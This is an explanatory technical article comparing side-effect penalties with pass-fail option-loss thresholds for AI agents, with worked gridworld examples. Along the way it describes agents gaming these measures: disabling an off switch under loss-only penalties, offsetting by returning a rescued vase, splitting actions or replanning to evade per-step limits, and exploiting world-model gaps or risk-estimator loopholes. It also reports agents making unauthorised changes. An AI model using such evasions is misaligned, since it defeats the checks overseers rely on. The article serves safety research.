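# Limiting an AI agent's side effects with a pass-fail threshold instead of a reward penalty

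## Option loss and the penalty usually placed on it

An impact measure is a number that expresses an AI agent's option loss, which is how much an action or plan reduces what the agent can still reach or achieve compared with a baseline. The baseline is often what would happen if the agent did nothing. Researchers proposed the best-known measures between 2016 and 2020 for agents that maximise a numerical reward and may do damage that nobody thought to include in that reward. Most published methods multiply option loss by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the task reward. A less common design sets a threshold and allows an action or plan only if its option loss can be shown to stay at or below that threshold, regardless of the task reward.

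Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the situation, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each state.

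Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 received $n$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^n$ today; at $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues for another step. The value of a state is the expected discounted total of rewards from there on, and an optimal policy maximizes that value.

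### The vase on the shortest path

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box from the hall to the kitchen as quickly as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function covers only the box and the time taken, so the robot scores slightly higher by going straight through the vase than by going around it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early standard statement of this problem, with much the same example. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also holds electrical sockets, walls and many other things that a robot can damage, and nobody can list them all. The paper therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Later research mostly pursued the penalty.

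A ban on all irreversible change would not work, because some tasks require it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts breaking the vase, which the robot can avoid by taking slightly longer to reach its goal, with breaking eggs, which is necessary to make an omelette.

Current AI agents still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The model made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of runs that met the user's goal. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes of any severity, which are not the same as lost options. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on language-model agents has mostly looked for side effects at evaluation time. The formal measures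 of side effects come from older work on reward-maximising agents in small simulated worlds.

### Three measures

Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, starts with how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of its own, at most 1. A state one step away has reachability $\gamma_r$, and a state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and $R$ is simply the best available probability of ever arriving. The option loss of being in state $s$ when the baseline state is $s'$ is then the average reduction in reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

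$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\bigl(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\bigr).$$

Because of the maximum with 0, states that have become easier to reach do not offset states that have become harder to reach.

Averaging over all states fixes a flaw in an earlier, simpler measure, which measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Under that measure, any irreversible act gets the maximum score, so once the robot has to break one thing, breaking a hundred more doesn't raise the score. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a gridworld, a small simulated room made of squares, where a box blocked the agent's way. Pushing the box in any direction made the starting position impossible to restore, but one push also left the box permanently stuck in a corner. Agents with the simpler measure took the shorter route and cornered the box, while agents with relative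 reachability took a slightly longer route that avoided this.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, equips the agent with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the best discounted total of that reward which the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty adds up how far the action shifts these totals, compared with a no-op, written $\varnothing$, the action of doing nothing for one step:

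$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|.$$

Since the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide this sum by a scale, such as the total $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ that the agent could collect after doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designer cares about. The experiments used random functions, 30 by default, and as few as five were enough. The proposed explanation is that the agent's abilities to pursue different goals are linked. For example, breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves the vase, including the one the designer forgot to specify.

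The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as much as losses, so the penalty covers more than option loss in the strict sense. Turner and colleagues counted gains because, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown raises its attainable totals, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with one choice of baseline, agents with the loss-only versions disabled an off switch, while agents with the absolute versions left it alone. The absolute versions also penalize improvements that the designer would welcome.

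The third measure, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rests on a simple rationale: side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Each possible future task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, and has a probability $F(i)$, which is equal for all states. The agent earns an auxiliary reward for its ability to do such tasks,

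$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right],$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy for task $i$ needs from $s$, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. This uses the reading of $\gamma$ as the chance of continuing: $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the current task stops at this step and the next one begins.

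In this form the measure is a bonus for keeping options, and it rewards the agent for stopping other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a second, imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state $s'$. The real agent collects the reward for task $i$ only once both have reached the goal, so $V_i^*$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}]$, and the agent gains nothing by preserving tasks that would have been impossible anyway. In a deterministic world, this value is the smaller of $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ and $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$. It falls short of $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$ by $\max(\gamma^{N_i(s')} - \gamma^{N_i(s)},\, 0)$, which is the term inside relative reachability. The bonus and the penalty then give the agent the same incentives, because they differ only by an amount that depends on the baseline, which the agent cannot affect.

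*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes the attainable-utility and future-task measures for protecting the agent's own options, when one might care more about the people around it. These measures use the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's abilities, so a loss to a person doesn't change the score unless it also changes what the agent can do.

### The choice of baseline

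The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works if only the agent changes the world. In the sushi test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a customer who would eat it. Eating is irreversible, so agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt. An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer has eaten the dish in that state too, so this baseline avoids such interference.

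The inaction baseline has its own flaw, called offsetting. For example, a robot may be rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation, and the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so each change counts once and undoing it later doesn't reduce the penalty. To detect delayed damage, the designer has to simulate what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both cases.

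The stepwise baseline can also go wrong. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, and does not reduce the penalty if it then closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the ordinary inaction baseline for this reason. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, considered the problem unsolved, because a good baseline would have to allow the robot to close the door but forbid it to put the rescued vase back.

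### One value worked out

Take a house with five states. While the vase is whole, the robot is in the hall, in a side passage or in the kitchen. Once the vase is broken, it is in the kitchen or the hall, and it no longer uses the passage. Hall to passage is one step and passage to kitchen is another, in either direction. A corridor joins hall and kitchen directly in one step, and the first trip through it breaks the vase. The robot starts in the hall. Nothing else moves, so the starting-state and inaction baselines coincide. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$ the reachabilities are:

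| Target state | From the hall, vase whole (baseline) | From the kitchen, vase broken | From the kitchen, vase whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, whole | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Passage, whole | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen, whole | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen, broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Hall, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the robot takes the corridor, it can never reach the first three states again. Their reductions are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The two states with a broken vase have become easier to reach and count as 0, so the option loss is $2.71/5 = 0.542$. If the robot takes the passage, the hall is two steps away (a reduction of 0.19) and the kitchen with a broken vase is slightly further away (0.09), so the option loss is $0.28/5 = 0.056$. While the robot is still in the passage, the option loss is 0.038. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the corridor would score $3/5 = 0.6$ and the route through the passage exactly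 0, because the robot can undo every step of that route.

### Task reward minus weight times option loss

The usual objective puts the two quantities on one scale. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $d$ the option loss, $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline state and $\lambda \ge 0$ the weight. Lindner and colleagues showed that this form covers most proposals in the literature up to 2021. It remains the usual one: *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes side-effect methods as typically setting a baseline and penalising deviations from it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents, with a weight that changes during use.

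The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of task reward that offsets one unit of option loss. Suppose the robot in the five-state house earns 10 for reaching the kitchen, which ends the task, and loses 1 for each move, with no discounting of rewards. Taking the corridor then scores $9 - 0.542\lambda$. The detour scores $8 - 0.094\lambda$, since it incurs a small option loss in the passage and another in the kitchen. Staying in the hall scores 0. For $\lambda$ below about 2.2, the robot takes the corridor and breaks the vase. Between 2.2 and about 85 it takes the detour, and above 85 it stays in the hall.

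Here the useful range of $\lambda$ is wide, but it depends on the rewards as much as on the vase. If the robot lost six moves' worth of reward by taking the detour, instead of one, it would still break the vase at any $\lambda$ up to about 13. Turner and colleagues suggested reading $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. In their own experiments, the agent's behavior could change abruptly with $\lambda$. The agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, which ended the episode. No auxiliary reward is attainable after the end, so the unscaled penalty equals the scale they divide it by. The scaled penalty is therefore 1, and the net reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. At any $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished.

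In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues deliberately chose a penalty over a constraint. A robot that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, however much someone wants one, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. A penalty lets the robot break eggs when the reward is large enough, but still stops it from breaking a vase to save a moment. This is a good argument against an absolute ban on making one particular state unreachable. It is a weaker argument against a limit on a graded measure such as relative reachability, because such a limit can allow some broken eggs.

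All of these measures take a lot of computation. Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, and the 2018 experiments also used a perfect simulator for the outcomes of doing nothing. In the 2020 experiments, the exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled the puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without any auxiliary reward. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reported that attainable utility preservation scales to more complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which patterns grow and die by fixed rules. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, particularly because they require observable states.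 Advanced agents can work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe in full.

### World model, specification and verifier

A penalty can work with rough estimates of option loss that the agent learns as it acts. Showing beforehand that a plan stays within a limit requires more than rough estimates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines three useful terms for this. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it, including what is uncertain. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong, the proof may not hold in the real house. In the five-state example,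 the list of moves is the world model, and "option loss at most 0.1 in every state along the way" could serve as the specification. The arithmetic then proves that the detour meets the specification and the corridor does not.

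## What a pass-fail rule says and what is checked

A pass-fail rule fits on one line. If $L(x)$ is the option loss of a candidate $x$ and $d$ is the threshold, the agent may carry out $x$ only if

$$L(x) \le d.$$

The agent picks the candidate with the highest task reward among those that pass. The reward does not affect the test. With $d = 0.1$ in the five-state house, the corridor fails at 0.542 whether reaching the kitchen is worth 10 or 10 million.

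Simple rules of this kind already exist in work on safe exploration, which tries to keep an agent safe while it learns. Krakovna and colleagues describe methods in which the agent does not take an action that would make its starting state too hard to reach. Such a rule protects only the option of returning to that state. With many options, uncertain outcomes and long sequences of actions, "option loss at most $d$" can mean several different things, and a plan that passes one version can fail another.

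### Action, plan or policy

The version that needs the least computation tests each action just before the agent takes it, but it can miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the total it can collect is only 1 lower. Compared with being shut down, the difference would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996. A test that only compares disabling the switch with doing nothing at the first step therefore measures a change of 1, and any threshold between 1 and 250 lets the agent disable the switch. Turner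 and colleagues used a penalty instead of a threshold, but their learning agent failed the off-switch test because it relied on this one-step comparison.

Testing a whole plan (a fixed sequence of actions) catches effects that appear before the plan ends, but the designer has to decide where along the plan to measure. Suppose a robot borrows the fire extinguisher from the hall for an hour and puts it back. The option loss measured at the end is zero, although for that hour nobody could have used it to put out a fire. Testing every state along the plan would detect the loss.

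Unlike a fixed plan, a policy can react to chance events. Testing a policy takes the most computation because the test has to cover every situation the policy might lead to. The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues applies to policies. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, the verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. Relative reachability also runs from 0 to 1, so for a limit on option loss the permissible set is the interval from 0 to $d$.

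### Losses only, or any change

Krakovna and colleagues put relative reachability and attainable utility into one general formula,

$$\sum_i w_i\, f\bigl(V_i(s') - V_i(s)\bigr),$$

where $V_i$ is the value of option $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $s'$ is the baseline state and $s$ the state under test. If $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, only losses count. If $f(z) = |z|$, gains count as well, which helps with off switches.

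The choice of measure can change whether an action passes. When the robot in the five-state house reaches the kitchen through the passage, its losses add up to 0.28, so its option loss is $0.28/5 = 0.056$. Two other states have become easier to reach, by the same total, so counting every change gives $0.56/5 = 0.112$. At $d = 0.1$, the harmless detour passes if only losses count but fails if every change does. It fails partly because the robot is now in the kitchen, where its owner sent it. A designer who switches from one measure to the other therefore has to choose the threshold again.

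### The average or every option

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss of option $i$, from 0 for no loss to 1 for complete destruction. With $N$ options, the rule can limit the average or the largest single loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i \le d \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_i \ell_i \le d.$$

Suppose there are 100 equally weighted options and the agent destroys one of them entirely. The average loss is 0.01, which passes a threshold of 0.05. The agent could destroy five options and still pass. If the test uses the largest single loss instead, destroying even one option fails at any threshold below 1, because that option's loss is 1. Any action that passes the largest-loss test also passes the average-loss test at the same threshold, since an average can't exceed its largest term.

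An average also depends on how many options the designer lists. Suppose the world model of the five-state house includes 23 more states that the robot can't reach from the hall or the kitchen, such as rooms behind a locked door. Each adds zero to the sum but still counts in the average, so the corridor's option loss falls from 0.542 to $2.71/28 = 0.097$. At $d = 0.1$, the robot is now allowed to break the vase. Adding these states doesn't change the result of the every-option test.

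The every-option rule is rigid. Once the cook has broken an egg, the state with the egg whole is gone, its loss is 1, and the omelette fails at any threshold below 1. The old objection that constraints are too inflexible therefore applies fully to this rule. Weighting the options is a compromise between the two rules. If the weights add up to 1 and one option has a weight greater than $d$, an agent that completely destroys that option fails, even if it damages nothing else. But the designer then has to know in advance which options deserve extra weight, and a general measure was meant to avoid the need for such lists.

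### Expected, probable or worst-case loss

If chance affects the outcome, $L$ is a random quantity. The designer can limit its expected value, limit the probability that it exceeds $d$, or demand that it never exceeds $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le d, \qquad P(L > d) \le \delta, \qquad P(L \le d) = 1.$$

All three types are common in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to maximize reward under safety constraints. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) listed seven formulations that differ in type and in whether they limit each step or a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the second type for costs that add up over time, where the probability that the total exceeds a threshold must stay below a small number.

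Four simple plans show how far the verdicts can diverge. Here $d$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05.

| Plan | Expected loss | Chance of a loss above 0.05 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.045 for certain | 0.045, pass | 0, pass | 0.045, pass |
| 1% chance of losing everything, otherwise nothing | 0.01, pass | 1%, pass | 1, fail |
| 10% chance of losing 0.2, otherwise nothing | 0.02, pass | 10%, fail | 0.2, fail |
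| 1% chance of losing everything, otherwise 0.045 | 0.055, fail | 1%, pass | 1, fail |

A 1% chance of losing everything has a lower expected loss than the certain loss of 0.045. The middle test ignores how bad the unlikely outcomes are. Neither of these two tests implies the other, as the last two rows show.

A strict enough limit on the expected loss guarantees the probability limit. By Markov's inequality, $P(L > d)$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[L]/d$, so an expected loss of at most $\delta d = 0.0025$ would be enough here. That limit would also reject the second plan, even though its chance of exceeding the threshold is well within the probability limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

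A designer may want to limit the probability that the agent ever enters a state with option loss above $d$. Wachi and colleagues describe this problem as hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of steps in such states instead. That number is never smaller than the probability, so a limit on it also limits the probability, but it can be far too strict when damage is irreversible. If a plan has a 1% chance of breaking the vase on the first of 100 steps, and a broken vase stays broken, the expected number of steps with a broken vase is about 1, which is 100 times the probability the designer wants to limit.

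The worst-case test gives the strongest protection and, as Wachi and colleagues note, usually the lowest reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that limits on every step are hard for a learning agent to satisfy, because the agent must stay within them whatever random events occur. Engineers therefore often enforce these limits with an external filter that blocks unsafe actions. The worst-case test is also useless if the world model gives every disaster some tiny probability, because every plan then fails.

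### Per-step thresholds and a budget

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 per step, and the agent takes twenty steps that each lose 0.04 compared with doing nothing at that step. Every step passes, but if each one destroys a different four of the original 100 equally weighted options, eighty are gone by the end, and the total loss is 0.8.

The stepwise inaction baseline causes this problem because it already includes earlier damage when the agent tests the next step. If the agent compared each state with the starting state, or with what would have happened had it never acted, it would find a loss of 0.08 after the second step and would have to stop after the first. Those baselines have the interference and offsetting problems described earlier, so a designer may still prefer the stepwise one and look for another way to limit the total loss.

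A per-step threshold is even weaker when the steps are finer. An action that loses 0.2 fails, but if the agent can divide it into five parts that lose 0.04 each, all five pass. A threshold on the total loss prevents this. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early forum post on attainable utility preservation, pointed out that when the agent adds up absolute changes, dividing an action into smaller ones can raise the sum but not lower it.

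Probabilities of harm accumulate in the same way. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the agent often came to harm even when the filter used the true probabilities. If every action carries a 0.1 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in 25 actions is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 0.93.

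The remedy is a cumulative budget $B$ for the whole task. Wachi and colleagues show that such a budget is equivalent to a per-step threshold that changes over time. Let $\eta_t$ be the budget that remains before step $t$, and $\ell_t$ the loss at that step. Then

$$\eta_0 = B, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - \ell_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for losses. The discounted total stays within $B$ exactly when $\ell_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. Without discounting ($\gamma_c = 1$) the agent simply subtracts each loss from what remains. A budget of 0.2 then covers five steps that lose 0.04 each, and the sixth fails.

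To limit lasting damage, the designer should leave out the discount. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, dividing the remaining budget by 0.9 after every step partly refills it. An agent with a budget of 0.2 can lose 0.02, have 0.18 left, and start the next step with $0.18/0.9 = 0.2$ again. It can repeat this forever without exceeding its budget, yet after fifty steps the undiscounted total is 1, which can mean every option is gone.

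The equivalence also requires that no loss is negative, so a step that restores options adds nothing back to the agent's budget. An agent that opens and closes a door all day may use up its budget even though the house is unchanged. Adding to the budget when options are restored would avoid this but bring back offsetting, since the robot could then recover part of its budget by putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

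The agent also has to keep track of the impact it has already had. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the designer gives the agent an impact budget, measured in units of a small reference action such as making one paperclip. The first version of the rule counted only the future part of each plan against this budget. An agent pressing a button that may bring a reward might never plan more than five presses, but after five failures it could make a new plan with a full budget and so keep pressing indefinitely. The post fixed this by also counting past impacts against every plan except doing nothing. In an MDP, the remaining budget then has to be part of the state.

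### Proved safe, proved unsafe and undecided

Outside small examples, a verifier can rarely compute $L$ exactly before the agent acts, but it can often compute bounds $L^- \le L \le L^+$. The verifier has proved the plan safe if $L^+ \le d$ and unsafe if $L^- > d$. Otherwise the plan is undecided, and it fails under a rule that requires proof of safety beforehand.

In the five-state house, the verifier can build an upper bound from routes. Any route it finds from the new state to a target proves that the target is at least that reachable, and a target without a known route counts as unreachable. Suppose the verifier has the baseline values and is checking the robot's arrival in the kitchen through the passage. So far it has found the best routes to every state except the hall with the vase whole. That state counts as a loss of 1, one of the broken-vase states adds 0.09, and the upper bound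 is $1.09/5 = 0.218$. At $d = 0.1$ the plan is undecided, so the robot may not carry it out. When the verifier finds the two-step route back to the hall, the bound falls to 0.056 and the plan passes, though it was just as harmless before. To prove that the corridor is unsafe, the verifier must instead show that enough of the states with a whole vase can no longer be reached.

If the upper bound is correct, the rule never passes a plan whose option loss exceeds $d$ in the world model. Ordinary testing cannot guarantee this. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with various kinds of testing in the lower half. Level 9 requires an upper bound on the true probability of failure that is sure to hold, and a formal proof that this probability is zero also qualifies. People do not have to understand the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. Checking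 a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted system could supply the proof. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read.

The verifier can also use a worst case for the parts of the world that are hardest to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list a person's possible behaviors instead of assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for each behavior. This makes the model easier to defend but the upper bound larger.

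Large upper bounds rule out useful plans. Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards on each of up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent kept a set of theories about the rewards and updated their probabilities as it learned. For each action, one of the filters took the highest probability of an explosion under any sufficiently plausible theory and rejected the action if that probability was above the threshold. This bound holds only with high probability, and only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

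Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on how plausible a theory had to be for the filter to include it. When the filter included very implausible theories, it rejected almost all actions, even at the more lenient thresholds, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. When it used only the most plausible theories, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true explosion probability was 0.5. A cautious filter can therefore make an agent nearly useless, and restricting it to more plausible theories allows more actions but weakens the guarantee.

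### Optimization pressure

Dalrymple and colleagues require that an AI system can satisfy a safety specification completely, and they explain in a footnote that this relieves optimization pressure. Under a weighted penalty, the agent gains from every further reduction in measured option loss, so it always has a reason to look for ways to lower the measurement, including ways that protect nothing, such as offsetting. Under a pass-fail rule with $d = 0.05$, the agent gains nothing by lowering the measurement from 0.04 to 0.01. This is an advantage, but some pressure remains close to the threshold. A plan that measures 0.06 becomes available if the agent can lower the measurement by 0.01, even in a way that protects nothing.

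The agent also still searches for high reward among the plans that pass, and this search can lead it to a plan that passes only because the world model is wrong. Suppose the model of the house omits the vase. There are then only three states, and the corridor is an ordinary two-way link. The computed option loss for the corridor is $0.1/3 = 0.033$, so both routes pass at $d = 0.1$. The robot takes the corridor because it scores 9 there and 8 on the detour, and it breaks the vase even though the proof is valid.

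A rare verifier error can have a large effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible plans are harmful and 100 are harmless. The verifier passes all the harmless plans and, because of gaps in the world model, 1% of the harmful ones, or nine plans. An agent choosing at random among the 109 plans that pass would pick a harmful one about 8% of the time. But harmful plans are often shortcuts, and if any of the nine earns more reward than every harmless plan, an agent that maximizes reward will pick a harmful plan every time.

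Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem in terms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning. Bengio and colleagues list a similar open problem, that an agent proposing actions to a learned risk estimator might learn to find loopholes in it. They also point out that if the harm detector can fail in some hard-to-reach states, an agent can try to reach those states, where harm could go unrecorded.

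The footnote's claim therefore holds for the option-loss measure but not for the search as a whole. The pressure would ease further if the agent had a task it could complete, such as "reach the kitchen within three moves," instead of a reward to maximize. Both routes would then do equally well, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the corridor, though it might still take the corridor by chance.

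### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for how far a proof carries over to the real world. Suppose that the specification covers $n$ steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If a verifier has proved that a policy meets the specification in the model, the policy meets it in reality with probability at least

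$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.905. A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step therefore leaves up to a 9.5% chance that the guarantee fails somewhere in 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the probability that the guarantee holds throughout could be as low as about 0.37. Raising the 100-step value to 0.99 requires a model with an error rate of about 0.0001 per step.

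The multiplication assumes that the limit $\varepsilon$ applies at each step given that the model has been right so far. Without that assumption, adding up the error probabilities still guarantees at least $1 - n\varepsilon$, or 0.9 in the first example. Both figures are lower limits, because many errors in a world model are unrelated to option loss and do no harm.

The source of the figure for $\varepsilon$ matters more. If engineers estimate it by checking the model on typical situations, it describes only those situations. An agent that seeks high reward may spend its time in unusual situations where the model is too optimistic, and the error rate there could be close to 1. The calculation is therefore reliable only if $\varepsilon$ holds along the path the agent actually takes.

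Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and approving it only for a limited period before it must be verified again. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but splitting the work does not by itself make the whole run safer. If each of ten ten-step blocks has a guarantee of $0.999^{10}$, the combined guarantee is the same 0.905. Safety improves if people use what they learn between blocks to correct the world model before the next block begins.

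## How a threshold and a weight choose different plans

Suppose an agent has three plans. It can stay where it is, for a task score of 0 and an option loss of 0. It can do the job carefully, for a score of 0.3 and an option loss of 0.2. It can do the job fast, for a score of 1 and an option loss of 0.5. Under a weighted penalty, the agent picks the plan with the highest net score, which is the task score minus $\lambda$ times the option loss.

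| Plan | Task score | Option loss | Net score at $\lambda = 1$ | Net score at $\lambda = 2$ | Net score at $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Fast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

At any weight below 2, the agent picks the fast plan. At any weight above 2, it stays, as if avoiding option loss took strict priority over reward. It never picks the careful plan, because that plan beats staying only at weights below 1.5 and beats the fast plan only at weights above about 2.33. Finer tuning doesn't help. Raising the weight from 1.99 to 2.01 switches the agent from the most damaging plan to doing nothing.

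With a threshold below 0.2, only staying passes. With a threshold of at least 0.2 but below 0.5, the careful plan also passes, and the agent picks it because it scores higher than staying. From 0.5 upward, every plan passes and the agent picks the fast one. A designer who would accept an option loss of 0.2 but not 0.5 can therefore get the careful plan with a threshold, but not with a fixed weight.

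### The shape of the trade-off curve

A graph with option loss on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis shows why. All points with the same net score lie on a line whose slope is the weight $\lambda$, and the agent picks the plan on the highest such line. The line from the stay plan to the fast plan has a height of 0.4 at the careful plan's option loss of 0.2. The careful plan scores 0.3, which is below that line, so at every weight at least one of the other two plans has a higher net score. If the careful plan scored 0.5, it would lie above the line, and the agent would pick it at any weight between about 1.67 and 2.5.

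With more plans, a fixed weight can select only those on the upper envelope, the outline of a string stretched tight over the top of the points. If the trade-off curve is concave, meaning that each further unit of option loss adds less score than the one before, every plan on the curve is also on the envelope, and some weight selects it. The curve in the three-plan example isn't concave, because score rises by 1.5 per unit over the first 0.2 of option loss and by 2.33 per unit over the next 0.3. The curve for the five-state house was concave. The detour gained most of the score for little option loss, and the corridor added only 1 more for a much larger loss, so the detour won over a wide range of weights.

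Curves are likely to be non-concave when a task produces its benefit only near its end. For example, digging half a trench for a water pipe ruins half the lawn and brings no water.

A continuous range of plans does not remove the problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about training neural networks under constraints, give an example in which the task is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while $\sin x$ stays at or below a limit $\varepsilon$. As $x$ grows, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the solution is the largest permitted $x$, which is $\arcsin \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that is $\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.866. The version with a fixed coefficient $c$ is to minimise

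$$\cos x + c \sin x.$$

This function is concave in $x$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. It equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and exceeds any limit below 1. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. No coefficient selects a compromise between the two ends. In the terms used above, the score is $1 - \cos x$ and the option loss is $\sin x$. An option loss of 0.5 then gives a score of 0.134, compared with 0.5 on the straight line between the two ends.

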